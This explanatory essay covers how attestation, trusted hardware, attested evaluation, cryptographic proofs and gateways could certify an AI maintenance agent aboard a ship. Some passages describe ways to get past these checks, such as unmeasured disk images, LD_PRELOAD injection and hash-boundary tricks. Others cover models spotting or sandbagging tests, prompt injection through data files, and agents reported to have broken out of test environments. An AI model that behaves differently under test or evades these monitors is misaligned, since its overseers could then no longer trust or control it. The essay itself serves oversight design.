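They recommended packing each folder into a single archive that preserves the filenames, and hashing the archive. They also suggested labelling each package with its purpose and having the software check the label, so that it would reject a package approved for a different purpose. The audit's summary lists the problem as resolved, but its detailed review of the fixes lists it as unresolved. Meta replied that the folders cannot introduce unmeasured code. This is a reasonable defence for a service whose main purpose is to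 keep messages private. It would not satisfy the ship's inspector, because different weights or a different prompt can change the agent's conduct without any new code.

Joining files end to end before hashing them causes a similar problem, because the hash does not depend on where one file stops and the next begins. Suppose the permissions file comes first and the system prompt second. Moving the last line of the permissions file to the start of the prompt leaves the hash unchanged, but turns an enforced limit on the pump into an instruction that the model may not follow.

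A correct hash also doesn't show what the measured software does. Outside reviewers could not rebuild WhatsApp's software from public source code and confirm that they got the same hash. Hess and colleagues imagined an engineer exploiting this to secretly add a boot loader that compared only the first 4 bytes of each 32-byte hash. Four bytes have only about 4.3 billion possible values, so an attacker could keep altering a malicious file until those bytes matched. Meta has since tightened its build process, but the software was still not fully reproducible at the last review.

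### What the audit found outside the measurement

Private Processing has a problem similar to the ship's, because the people operating the machines are among those it has to guard against. It runs inside confidential virtual machines on AMD processors with Nvidia GPUs, and the user's phone checks an attestation before sending any messages. Six consultants examined it in February 2025, before its launch, and found 28 issues, eight of which they rated high severity.

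One of the eight concerned a disk image that the host computer supplied when the virtual machine started. The measurement did not cover this image, which contained environment variables, the named values that programs read as they start. An insider could put a malicious library on the disk and set the variable LD_PRELOAD to make Linux load it into a program. The attacker's code would then run with full privileges, and the attestation would remain valid.

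Another finding concerned the ACPI tables, which describe the computer's hardware to its operating system and may contain small programs. The auditors supplied a table for a fake device and used it to write a value of their choice into the virtual machine's memory during startup, again without changing the measurement. A third high-severity finding was that the software did not check the GPU's attestation, so the phone's checks did not cover the hardware that ran the language model.

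Measuring a part is also useless if the system runs anyway when the check fails. The auditors altered a file so it no longer matched its published hash. The checking program reported an error and stopped, but the main service still started. They rated this low severity, perhaps because an attacker would also need a way to exploit it. On the ship, the same mistake would let the agent run for a month with the wrong prompt.

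Meta fixed these four problems before launch. The system now accepts only certain environment variables with short, simple values, and includes the expected hash of the ACPI table in the launch measurement. It also checks the GPU and refuses to start the main service if a file check fails. Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues, partly resolved four, and left eight open, all of low or informational severity.

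Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that developers should either measure everything a TEE loads or treat it as potentially hostile. It also recommends negative testing, or feeding a system bad inputs to see whether it rejects them. The ship's certifier could do this by changing one part of the agent at a time, even a single word in the prompt, and checking that the quote changes. The test would find gaps only in parts the certifier thought to change, but it would have caught the failed file check in WhatsApp's system.

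An agent probably has more places for such gaps than WhatsApp's summariser. The maintenance agent, for example, keeps its memory for the whole voyage, while the summariser is supposed to keep nothing between sessions.

### What changes after launch

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that a TEE's attestation describes its launch state. The ship's agent starts to change soon afterwards. Suppose that on day 3 a crew member dismisses a pump's vibration alarm as false, and the agent notes that it should ignore such alarms from that pump. On day 20, it ignores a real one. Every measured file still matches its reference value. Hashing the agent's memory would show that it had changed, but a month of normal work would change it too.

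Repeating the measurement during the voyage can reveal changes to the parts that should stay fixed. At a reading speed of one gigabyte a second, hashing the 35-gigabyte weights takes 35 seconds. Doing this once a day would add almost no overhead, but doing it before each of the day's 200 actions would take almost two hours. Either way, the hash would cover only the file on disk, not the copy in the GPU's memory.

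New tools are easier to handle, because the operating system can measure a program when it loads. *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Sailer, Zhang and colleagues, 2004) describes a modified Linux kernel that extends measured boot in this way. The kernel hashes each program and library before loading it, adds the hash to a log, and extends a TPM register with the hash. If the agent installs a new tool on day 12 and runs it, the inspector can find the tool's hash in the log, unless someone has restarted the workstation since. But many agent tools are scripts or text descriptions, which the kernel may treat as ordinary data unless someone configures it to measure them.

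A list of file hashes can show which program was loaded, but not what the program can do. To address this, *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) proposed running programs inside a trusted virtual machine, for a language such as Java, that can examine a program's structure and monitor it as it runs. A verifier could then check for a property, such as whether a program obeys certain limits on its inputs, instead of comparing exact hashes, so two programs with different hashes could both pass. On the ship, this approach might confirm that every pump command passes through the permission check, because that is a property of the harness's code. It would help little with the model, because nobody can tell from its billions of weights whether it follows a rule such as "never postpone an urgent repair".

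A more recent approach is to attest to the agent's actions. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system built for agents on shared supercomputers, where a hostile instruction hidden in a data file might take over an agent with valid credentials. Each agent has a profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools it may use and sets limits on things such as running time. A monitor on each computer records the agent's requests to the operating system and regularly sends signed evidence to a central verifier. The verifier compares the evidence with the profile and can slow, suspend or stop the agent.

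When evidence arrived every second, AEGIS detected all four types of attack that Li and colleagues had implemented, typically in less than a second. It raised no false alarms on the harmless tasks they tried. The profiles alone detected only 75% of attacks, and the system needed a list of known attack patterns to catch the rest. Those other attacks presumably stayed within the limits, as would an agent on the ship that set the pump to a permitted speed at the wrong moment.

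AEGIS also assumes that the attacker lacks administrator rights and that the central verifier is reachable. Neither assumption holds on the ship, where the holder controls the workstation and there is no link to shore.

### A manifest for the ship's agent

A *manifest* is a list of an agent's parts with a hash for each. The hash of the whole manifest can then identify the agent configuration. For the maintenance agent, it might look like this:

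| Part | Fixed or changing | How to measure it | When to measure it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and adapters | Fixed | Hash of each file, with its name and purpose | At every load, and daily as a check on the disk |
| Inference software, harness and settings | Fixed | Hashes of all program and settings files | At every start |
| System prompt | Fixed, apart from values such as the date | Hash of the template and of any file that fills it in | At every start, and before loading an edited version |
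| Tools | Fixed unless the agent can install more | Hashes of each program and its description | At every start, and before a new tool runs |
| Permissions | Fixed | Hash of the rules file | At every start, and before any change takes effect |
| Manuals and search index | Fixed at sea, may change in port | Hash of each document and of the index | After every update |
| Long-term memory and session records | Changing | Hash of the starting contents, then of each saved version | At every save |
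| Text the model is working on | Changing constantly | No useful reference value; action logs may preserve it | Not applicable |

Hashing each saved version of the memory would let the inspector detect a later edit, as long as the holder could not replace the hashes too. The hashes would not show whether the agent had good reason to write what it did. Wiping the memory before each voyage would give the agent the same starting point every time, but it would lose whatever it had learned about the engine.

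No single party can supply the whole manifest. The model's publisher knows the weights, the developer knows the prompt, harness and tools, and the shipping company has the manuals for its engines. Each could sign the hashes of its own parts, and the certifier could sign the manifest that combines them. If the developer later changed the prompt, the manifest's hash would change, and the individual hashes would show which part had changed.

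The certifier's signature on the combination matters because, as the HarnessRisk tests showed, a model can be much safer in one harness than in another. But if the certificate required an exact hash for everything, it would become invalid whenever the engine's maker corrected a manual. The certifier could instead fix the hashes of the model, harness, prompt, tools and permissions, and accept any manual signed by the engine's maker. The certificate would then cover some combinations the certifier had never tested.

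### TRACE, a proposed standard record

In August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it had received TRACE, an open specification for hardware-backed records of what an AI agent ran and did. The developer preview, *TRACE v0.1*, appeared that June. Each record is an Entity Attestation Token, and most of its fields reuse existing standards. The example record includes the following:

| Field | What it contains | Existing standard |
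|---|---|---|
| Subject | Name of the running agent | SPIFFE, for identifying running software |
| Model | Provider, version and hash of the weights | SPDX or CycloneDX, for listing components |
| Runtime | Type of TEE and its measurement | |
| Policy | Hash of the rules and whether the system enforces them | |
| Data class | Sensitivity of the data, such as "confidential" | |
| Tool transcript | Number of tool calls and a hash of their record | MCP and A2A, for connecting agents to tools and other agents |
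| Build provenance | How the software was built | SLSA, for documenting software builds |
| Appraisal | The verifier's verdict | EAR, an IETF draft |
| Transparency | Address of an entry in a public log | SCITT, for logs that allow only additions |

Putting all this under one signature makes it harder to pair a genuine attestation with a different agent's list of tool calls. However, the example has no separate fields for the system prompt, reference documents or memory. A developer could build the prompt into the software image so that the runtime measurement would cover it, but this would not work for memory that changes during the voyage.

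Whether the hash of the weights can be trusted also depends on who calculated it. The TRACE example names a Claude model, whose weights Anthropic does not release, so a customer's machine could only copy a hash that Anthropic supplied. Gloria Z describes a similar limit, where a user verifies an agent's software inside a TEE but the agent gets its answers from Claude on a server outside the TEE. The TRACE example is clearly an illustration, not the record of a real run, because its timestamp is in June 2025 and its log entry is in June 2026.

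OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing products, contributed the specification. The Linux Foundation lists AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi as joint developers, although TII (2026) describes Microsoft only as a supporter. AMD and Intel sell processors that can produce the records. In June, OPAQUE (2026) launched a new version of its commercial platform and Agent Manifest, an open standard meant to give agents a verifiable identity. AMD, Intel and OPAQUE would benefit if customers or regulators began to demand these records.

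According to Infosecurity Magazine, TRACE's software library had almost 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks. This suggests some interest but doesn't show how many organisations use the library, because automated systems can download it many times. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, said that with general adoption "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did". The second claim is too strong, because a transcript with three tool calls proves only that the software recorded three. The agent might have made a fourth through a route the software did not monitor.

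The first version of TRACE supports Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia's H100 and OPAQUE's own platform, but not a TPM alone, so the engine-room workstation could not produce a TRACE record. The shipping company would have to replace it with a server that has one of these TEEs.

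## From a known configuration to a certificate about behaviour

The inspector can use a complete manifest and a valid quote to establish which agent the workstation loaded, but not whether that agent orders urgent repairs on time. Nobody can tell from a hash whether an agent is careful, so somebody has to run the agent and watch what it does.

Suppose the certifier has run the agent through 3,000 simulated engine faults and published the score. The inspector still has to believe that the certifier tested this configuration and reported the real result. The certifier's reputation may be enough to convince the inspector, but the certifier may also depend on fees from the developer. The developer may refuse to share its weights, and the certifier may refuse to share its tests, because a developer who has the tests can train the agent to pass them. Attested evaluation tries to solve these problems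 by running the tests inside a TEE.

### Running the tests inside protected hardware

The TEE loads the agent and the test set, hashes both, runs the tests and computes the score. The hardware then signs a statement that ties these together. For the maintenance agent, the statement might cover the following items:

H(manifest), H(test set), H(testing program), "0 failures in 3,000", nonce

If the manifest's hash matches the one that the workstation attests to in port, the score applies to the agent on the ship.

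*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to model cards, the short documents in which developers list a model's uses, limits and test scores. Readers normally have to trust the developer that these are accurate. Laminator runs a short script inside an Intel SGX enclave. The script measures a model's accuracy, fairness or resistance to deliberately altered inputs, and the processor signs the result. Hashing and signing added at most 0.35% to the time of an accuracy test. However, the models were small classifiers. The largest, which sorted photographs of faces by age, had 14.7 million parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter model is almost 5,000 times larger.

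*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how to audit a language model when the parties distrust each other. The TEE first proves which program it is running. The developer then sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and data. The program runs the tests in a sandbox so that hostile test code cannot tamper with the hashes. It releases only a total score, which goes into a public log with the signed statement. When someone later sends the model a prompt, a TEE loads the weights only if their hash matches the log. It returns the answer with a signature covering the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. A work order with such a signature would give the inspector much of what the quote in port cannot, but the workstation would need a TEE.

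Their prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on four processor cores in Amazon's cloud, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It generated 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, against 202 on a GPU without a TEE. The same number of cores without a TEE generated 2.04, so nearly all of the slowdown comes from lacking a GPU. The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's abstract gives a factor of 21.7, which matches the cost of the processor cores without a TEE instead.

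The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, while the 16-bit version on the GPU scored 58.9%. Schnabl and colleagues let a developer attest that a compressed model came from a particular full one, so that others can accept an audit of the compressed model as an approximation of an audit of the full one. The 7.5-point gap is a good reason not to accept that approximation, even if part of the gap came from the GPU version's different context size.

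*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) added the missing GPU by combining Intel TDX with an Nvidia H100. Its "proof of evaluation" contains hashes of the model, the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), the test set and the score, along with the GPU's own attestation. With the test set in protected memory, producing this proof lengthened an MMLU run by 0.93% to 2.46% on three models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B, it added 12 seconds to a run of almost eight minutes. These figures leave out the TEE's own slowdown, because the baseline was the same protected machine without the extra measurements.

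A large test set may have to stay on disk, where someone could change it between the hashing and the test. PAL*M therefore hashes each record, together with its position in the set, as it is read, and multiplies the results. The product does not depend on the order of multiplication, so the program can read the records in random order and still get the expected value, but altering or swapping records changes it. This protection raised the overhead to between 7.69% and 11.24%.

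Chantasantitam and colleagues left physical attacks and side channels (such as timing leaks) out of their threat model. That is reasonable when the certifier runs the tests in its own building, but much less reasonable when the machine is in the holder's engine room.

All three prototypes tested models on fixed sets of data, such as exam questions or photographs. To evaluate the maintenance agent, a TEE would also have to run the agent's harness and tools against a simulated engine, and the signed statement would need to include a hash of the simulator. If a bug in the simulator counted a missed repair as a success, the hardware would sign the wrong score. Duddu and colleagues point out that attestation guarantees which computation took place, not that it was correct.

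### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Cryptography offers a way to check a model's output without trusting a hardware vendor. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash. Whoever runs the model then attaches to each reply a proof that the committed weights produced it from the given prompt. In a *zero-knowledge* proof, the checker learns nothing else about the weights.

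The difficulty has been the amount of computation these proofs require. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated them in September 2026 as still needing research, a category for techniques about five to ten years away, and found none on offer at the four vendors he examined. In November, Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve, tested on the 400-billion-parameter model Llama 4 Maverick. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 proves about 110 tokens a second, and that a proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. Proving took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo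 de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve would need about nine seconds at its reported rate, although the two measurements may not have used the same hardware.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a similar overhead, 41 to 50 times, for models that fit on one professional graphics card. Sable proved a 4,096-token sequence from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in 92.5 seconds. The proof was 134.8 mebibytes and took 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they suit models whose weights are already public.

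As a rough estimate for the ship, if each action involved one such sequence, proving a day's 200 actions would take the card about five hours. The month's proofs would fill about 790 gibibytes, and the inspector would need 32 hours to check them all on one core, or less to check a random sample. This is cumbersome but no longer clearly impractical. A real agent might call the model several times per action, which would multiply all three figures.

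A more awkward problem is that both systems prove a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, while ordinary inference uses floating-point numbers, whose rounding can vary from run to run. Solberg's whole-number version chose the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For FlashProve, Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number model's top choice at every token. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that such proofs concern a model the provider does not serve. The objection is weaker for the ship, because the company could run the whole-number version at sea, as long as the certifier had tested that version.

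Song's own design leaves normal inference unchanged and proves only randomly chosen pieces of it. With the default settings, it tolerates errors in the computation and in the generated tokens, up to just under half of each. Song built it to catch providers who substitute a cheaper model, and it may be enough for that. But the holder of the maintenance agent might only need to change one word in a work order, from "urgent" to "routine", and the design could miss a change that small.

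### What a clean test record supports

Whether the evidence comes from a TEE or a proof, the certificate is only as informative as the tests. Suppose the agent fails each task with an unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

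The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.1%. An agent that failed more often than that would fail at least once in more than 95% of such test series. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the agent would average six failures in the ship's 6,000 actions. The tests cannot show whether the agent fails far less often than this or never fails.

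| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Expected failures in 6,000 actions at that rate | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 36 | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6 | 99.8% |
| 18,000 | 0.017% | 1 | 63% |
| 350,000 | 0.00086% | 0.05 | 5% |

Schnabl and colleagues used the smallest number in the table for each benchmark. The certifier would need the largest before it could promise, with 95% confidence, at least a 95% chance of a voyage without failure. Running that many trials at one minute each would take 243 days on one machine, or two and a half days on a hundred. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%, or nine to ten failures during the voyage.

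The formula assumes independent trials, but simulated trials often aren't independent. If the certifier simulates 30 engine faults a hundred times each, with slightly different sensor readings, it has 3,000 results but has tested only 30 faults. The bound on the share of faults that the agent mishandles is then closer to 3/30, or 10%.

A developer can also undermine the bound by discarding failed runs, which is harder to notice. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. A developer who runs the whole evaluation 14 times therefore has about an even chance of getting at least one run with no failures, and the hardware's signature on that result will be genuine. The certifier can prevent this by starting every run itself or by requiring the developer to enter each run in a public log before it begins.

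### When the voyage differs from the tests

The bound also assumes that the voyage presents the same mix of situations as the tests. If the certifier simulated an engine in warm water and the ship sails to the Arctic, 3,000 trials without a failure put no limit on the failure rate there. The agent may still cope well, but the certifier would have to judge that from how similar the two settings are, because the formula doesn't account for the difference. Even on the expected route, the voyage is one long run rather than 6,000 separate tasks, so a mistaken note in the agent's memory on day 3 can cause the same failure every day until the ship reaches port.

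The average failure rate hardly matters when someone chooses inputs to make the agent fail. If one wording in 1,000 makes the agent postpone an urgent repair, a crew member who wants the repair postponed can expect to find that wording after about 1,000 attempts and can then use it every time. A cloud provider might notice and block the attempts, but someone with an offline copy can keep trying for as long as they like, unobserved. The certifier should include hostile inputs in its tests, but a clean result shows only that its own testers didn't find an input that worked.

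The agent itself may also treat a test differently from real work. Volkswagen's diesel software did this when it recognised emissions tests and applied full pollution controls only during them. An inspector can find such a rule by reading a harness's code, but no one can reliably find one by inspecting a model's weights. Attestation doesn't help, because it only confirms that the weights running at sea are the same ones that behaved well in the test.

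This is already a practical problem for evaluators. In a preliminary check by the outside evaluator Apollo Research, described in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model produced so many remarks about apparently being in a test that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published the same month, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Neither finding shows that a small model on a ship would do the same, and a model that recognises a test may still behave the same way outside it. Schnabl and colleagues mention deliberate underperformance in evaluations as a problem for audits, but their protocol cannot detect it.

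A simulated engine probably gives the agent many clues that it isn't real, such as sensor readings that are too clean or a dozen serious faults in one afternoon. The certifier could instead replay logs from real voyages, or score a random sample of the agent's actions after the ship returns. Scoring actions from the voyage avoids the problem of realism, but the results come too late for that voyage.

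### How far formal proof reaches

A formal proof covers every possible input, so it would make sampling and test detection irrelevant. But it requires an exact mathematical statement of what the agent must do and a proof method that can handle the whole system. For language-model agents, both are largely missing. The rule "Never postpone an urgent repair", for example, has no agreed mathematical definition, because deciding what is urgent is part of the agent's job.

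Existing proofs about neural networks cover much smaller systems than language models. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and took in a handful of numbers, such as distance and speed. A language model has billions of parameters, and statements about engine-room messages can't be as exact as statements about those numbers.

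Conventional code around the model is easier to verify. Programmers can prove that a small permission check never passes on a pump setting outside 40% to 90%, whatever the model outputs. This is probably the most useful formal guarantee available for the maintenance agent today, though it doesn't cover decisions within those limits.

The proofs that accompany attested evaluation and FlashProve are about their protocols. Chantasantitam and colleagues used the tool Tamarin to check that, under their assumptions, nobody could forge or replay a proof of evaluation. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to establish that FlashProve's protocol accepts only what it should. But according to Help Net Security, the team does not promise that its paper, Lean version and running code all describe the same system, and somebody has to compare the Lean statements by hand.

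### What existing certificates cover

Several established schemes would apply to parts of the ship's system, but none certifies how a language-model agent behaves.

| Scheme | What the assessment examines | Relevance to the ship |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 | A cryptographic module, at one of four security levels | The TPM's protection of its keys |
| Common Criteria | A product, against a written set of security claims | The TPM, and perhaps the operating system |
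| PSA Certified | The root of trust in chips for connected devices, and products built on it | An Arm-based controller, but not a typical workstation |
| SESIP | Platforms for connected devices, with reuse of results for certified parts | The same kinds of device as PSA Certified |
| DO-178C and DO-254 | The development of airborne software and electronic hardware | None directly, but a possible model for agents |
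| EU AI Act | A high-risk system's risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness | Probably none directly |

The four product-security schemes support the inspector's trust in the quote. At the higher levels of FIPS 140-3, for example, a module has to resist physical tampering, which matters when the holder can open the case. Certified components can still have flaws. In 2017, researchers found that certified Infineon chips, some of them TPMs, generated keys that outsiders could break.

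Aviation comes closer to certifying behaviour, but it doesn't rely only on testing the finished system. Under European and American rules, a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need three billion hours without such a failure to demonstrate this, or some 340,000 years of continuous running. The software standard DO-178C therefore covers how the software is developed, with 71 objectives for the most critical software. Developers must show that their tests exercise every decision in the code. They must also trace the code back to written requirements, which is impossible for a model's weights because they have no lines to trace.

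European work on machine learning is meant to fill this gap. In 2024, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published guidance for systems that assist people or work alongside them, and in November 2025 it proposed more detailed specifications. The industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been writing a related standard for developers. Under EASA's approach, the developer must define the conditions in which the model will operate and show that the training and test data cover them. This is a direct response to the warm-water problem, but it is easier to do for a model that finds runways in camera images than for an agent that reads free text. The 2024 guidance also assumes that learning stops before approval, whereas the maintenance agent keeps adding to its memory.

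Under the EU AI Act, a provider must put a high-risk system through a *conformity assessment* before selling it. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis report that the original deadlines have moved, and that the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as lifts. For most Annex III uses, the provider does the assessment itself. The Act affects marine equipment mainly through separate rules for that sector, so the ship's agent may never face this assessment. An agent that did pass would have documentation of its accuracy and robustness, but the Act does not require a hardware-signed link between the tested version and the one in use.

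### Changes that should void a certificate

A certificate should remain valid after a manual is corrected, but not after a change that makes the tests irrelevant. Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, but a provider can describe certain changes in advance and have them assessed along with the original system. The certifier could apply the same rule to the maintenance agent. The table below shows one possible policy.

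| Change | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|
| Weights, an adapter or the degree of compression | Void until the certifier repeats all the tests |
| Harness, its settings or the system prompt | Void until the certifier repeats all the tests |
| New tool or wider permission | Void until the certifier has tested the agent with it |
| Tighter permission | Valid after a short test that the agent can still do its job |
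| Inference software, graphics driver or GPU | Valid if a sample of earlier tests gives equivalent results |
| Security patch for firmware or the operating system | Valid once the certifier has approved the new reference value |
| Corrected engine manual | Valid if the engine's maker signed it and the agent passes tests on the affected pages |
| Growth of the agent's memory | Valid up to the age and size that the certifier tested |
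| Different engine, route or type of task | Void, although no hash changes |

Small settings deserve the strict treatment. In a trial on a Raspberry Pi, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis changed one digit in a settings file to give the model five retrieved passages per question instead of three, and the share of correct answers fell from 75% to 52%. A signature on a manual is not enough either. In the same trial, with validly signed falsehoods installed, the system gave no correct answer to 30 questions that it had previously got right.

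Security patches, by contrast, should not void the certificate for weeks, because the shipping company would then have a reason to leave known holes open. The certifier can avoid this by keeping the agent's test results separate from the list of acceptable firmware and operating systems, and by updating that list as soon as it has checked a patch.

Attested evaluation should make frequent retesting easier, since a TEE can run the same tests automatically and sign the new score. But a developer who repeatedly adjusts the agent until it passes the same 3,000 tests will fit it to those tests, even without seeing them. The certifier therefore needs some new tests for each round.

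The change of engine or route is the hardest to catch, because every measurement still matches. The certificate therefore has to state its conditions in terms that an inspector can check from other records, such as the engine's serial number or the ship's log. The measurements also still match when a new attack is discovered, because nothing on the ship has changed. The certifier may nevertheless have good reason to withdraw the certificate on day 12, when the workstation has no link to receive the notice.

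## Rules that protected hardware enforces while the agent runs

A certificate predicts how the agent will behave, and if the prediction is wrong, nobody ashore can act on it until the ship reaches port. An alternative is to restrict what the agent can do. If a component on board blocks every pump speed above 90%, the agent cannot set the pump to 95%, whatever its model outputs and however few faults the certifier simulated. This only works if the agent cannot tamper with the component. To satisfy an inspector, the holder must also be unable to tamper with it, which is why it is put in protected hardware.

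These designs differ in how much they fix in advance. A guardrail program can apply almost any rule a programmer can write, while a chip with one model's weights built into its circuits can run only that model.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

A guardrail checks an agent's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. People who use an agent over the internet usually have only the developer's word that it has one. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe a way to prove it:

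1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program, which handles everything that enters or leaves the agent, including tool calls.
2. A TEE loads the wrapper and measures it.
3. The developer then loads the agent into the wrapper. The TEE does not measure the agent, so its system prompt can stay secret.
4. For each request, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail. The TEE signs a statement containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the request and the response.
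5. The user checks the signature, works out the expected measurement from the public source code, and compares the hash with the request and response.

The last step took about 5 milliseconds and needs no network connection, so an inspector could do it on board.

Jin and colleagues built this for agents running in the OpenClaw harness, using Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as the TEE. As guardrails, they tried Llama Guard 3, a language model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web.

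| Step | Without a TEE | With a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard checks for unsafe content | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Agent answers in the same test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki checks the facts | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Agent answers in the same test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Signing added another tenth of a second, and the overall slowdown averaged 34%. The cost rose much more, because the TEE needed a rented computer at $0.192 an hour, while one that could run OpenClaw without the TEE was $0.0104 an hour. Over a 30-day voyage, the total would be $138 instead of about $7. Most of the difference comes from the extra memory the enclave requires.

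The team also simulated three attacks: changing a line of the guardrail's code, changing a random byte of the signed statement, and changing the response. The checks caught all 210 attempts, as expected if the hashes and signatures work.

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such a proof as a proof of safety. Llama Guard missed 46% of the unsafe messages in the test and flagged 11% of the safe ones. Loki let through 19% of the false claims. A malicious developer can study the open-source guardrail and look for wording that gets past it. Because the TEE does not measure the agent, an agent that can run commands inside the enclave might also bypass the guardrail. The researchers suggest letting developers load only prompts, which cannot execute anything. On the ship, the certifier could measure the agent too, since the inspector has no reason to let the agent's prompt stay secret from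 the certifier.

The prototype reached both the agent's model, GPT-5.1, and Llama Guard through online services rather than running them inside the enclave. The signed code specifies which services the wrapper calls, but the user has to trust those services to run the right models. The ship could not depend on outside services at sea, so both models would have to run on board.

This kind of proof also does not block anything by itself. If the holder bypasses the wrapper, the resulting work order lacks a valid proof, and a person or system has to refuse it.

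### A gateway that holds the keys

A gateway does the refusing by controlling something the agent needs, such as a password or the key to a machine. Suppose the maintenance agent can also adjust a cooling-water valve. The valve's controller obeys only commands with a valid authentication code, a short number that nobody can compute without a secret key. The key is in the gateway, a small separate computer with its own protected hardware. The agent can read the temperature and vibration sensors freely, but moving the valve takes several steps:

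1. The agent asks the gateway to move the valve from 50% to 60%.
2. The gateway sends the workstation a nonce and checks its quote against the approved configuration.
3. The gateway checks the request against its rules. The valve must stay between 20% and 80%, and can move by at most 10 percentage points every ten minutes.
4. If the request passes, the gateway adds a serial number and an authentication code to the command and sends it to the valve. The controller rejects any serial number it has already seen, so nobody can record a command and replay it.
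5. If the request fails, the agent receives a refusal as text and the valve stays where it is.

The limits hold for every possible output of the model. Even an agent under an attacker's control would need at least 50 minutes to take the valve from 80% to 20%, because that requires six moves. The certifier can check these few rules by reading them and testing the gateway's code, whereas it would have needed 350,000 clean trials to promise a 95% chance of a voyage without failure. The gateway also supplies the workstation with fresh nonces at sea.

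The rules have to cover sequences of actions, as the split payments in Yu and colleagues' simulated bank showed. An agent that could make six moves in a minute would get round a limit of 10 points per move just as easily, so the gateway has to keep a record of earlier commands. If a rule depends on temperature, the gateway also needs its own sensor, because the agent could otherwise report a false temperature that satisfies the rule. Even then, the gateway cannot determine whether 60% is the right setting today, and it cannot stop a crew member from turning the valve by hand.

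### Nvidia's platform for data centres

Nvidia has developed gateways for agents in data centres. In September 2026, Nvidia (2026) introduced its Open Agent Safety Platform, citing reports from several AI companies that their agents had broken out of test environments. The platform's open-source software, OpenShell, runs each agent in a sandbox. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*, the agent's only network path goes through a supervisor program, and the agent can use an online service without seeing the credentials for it.

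The hardware part, Sentry, runs on a BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. According to *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (Nvidia, 2026), this processor sits on the server's only path to the model, so Sentry can inspect what passes between the agent and the model without relying on the agent's reports or the server's main processor. Sentry also examines the memory in which the agent runs for signs of attack or misbehaviour. If an agent tries to cross its software boundary, Sentry can quarantine and stop it.

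The published evidence concerns OpenShell. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that Nvidia had agents try to gain write access to a protected software repository over twelve sessions totalling nine hours. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal that included write access. OpenShell's policy check rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

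This supports putting a fixed check behind an AI reviewer, since one error in 416 would be enough for a persistent attacker. But the fixed check had to stop only one bad approval. That proposal was also malformed, so the check may have rejected it for its format rather than its write access.

Nvidia's Justin Boitano said that, "from what we know", the platform could have prevented a swarm of OpenAI agents from hacking into the AI company Hugging Face (ETV Bharat, *Nvidia Unveils Security Platform To Stop AI Agents From Going Rogue*, 2026). This is an untested guess about another company's system, and Nvidia sells the hardware.

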